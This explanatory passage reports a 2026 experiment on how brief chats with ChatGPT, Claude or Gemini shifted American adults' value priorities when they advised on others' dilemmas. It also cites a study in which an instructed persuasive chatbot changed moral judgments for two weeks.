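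An experiment on values found a smaller and shorter-lived effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) had 200 American adults write advice about other people's real dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions not to recommend anything or argue for any values. The others read a fixed text that combined considerations from the same three models.

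Immediately afterwards, those who had talked with a model prioritized personal goals over social ones more than the readers did. The difference was 0.31 to 0.43 points on the questionnaire's scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. By the next dilemma, which they handled without a model, the difference had almost vanished.

The shift was in the direction that critics of Western individualism would predict, but most of it was towards ambition and status, which is different from wanting freedom from family duties. Participants' advice did not become more alike, and none of them was making a decision about their own life. All the participants were American, so the experiment also cannot show whether people in Nigeria or India would shift further.

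The effect might last longer when a model takes a side. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Teng and colleagues in which people chatted with a chatbot for five minutes. When the chatbot was instructed to change their moral judgments, the changes lasted two weeks, while neutral chats changed nothing. A model that told the woman in Lagos to follow custom or to defy it would be more like the persuasive chatbot than the neutral one, and she might have to live with her decision for much longer than two weeks.
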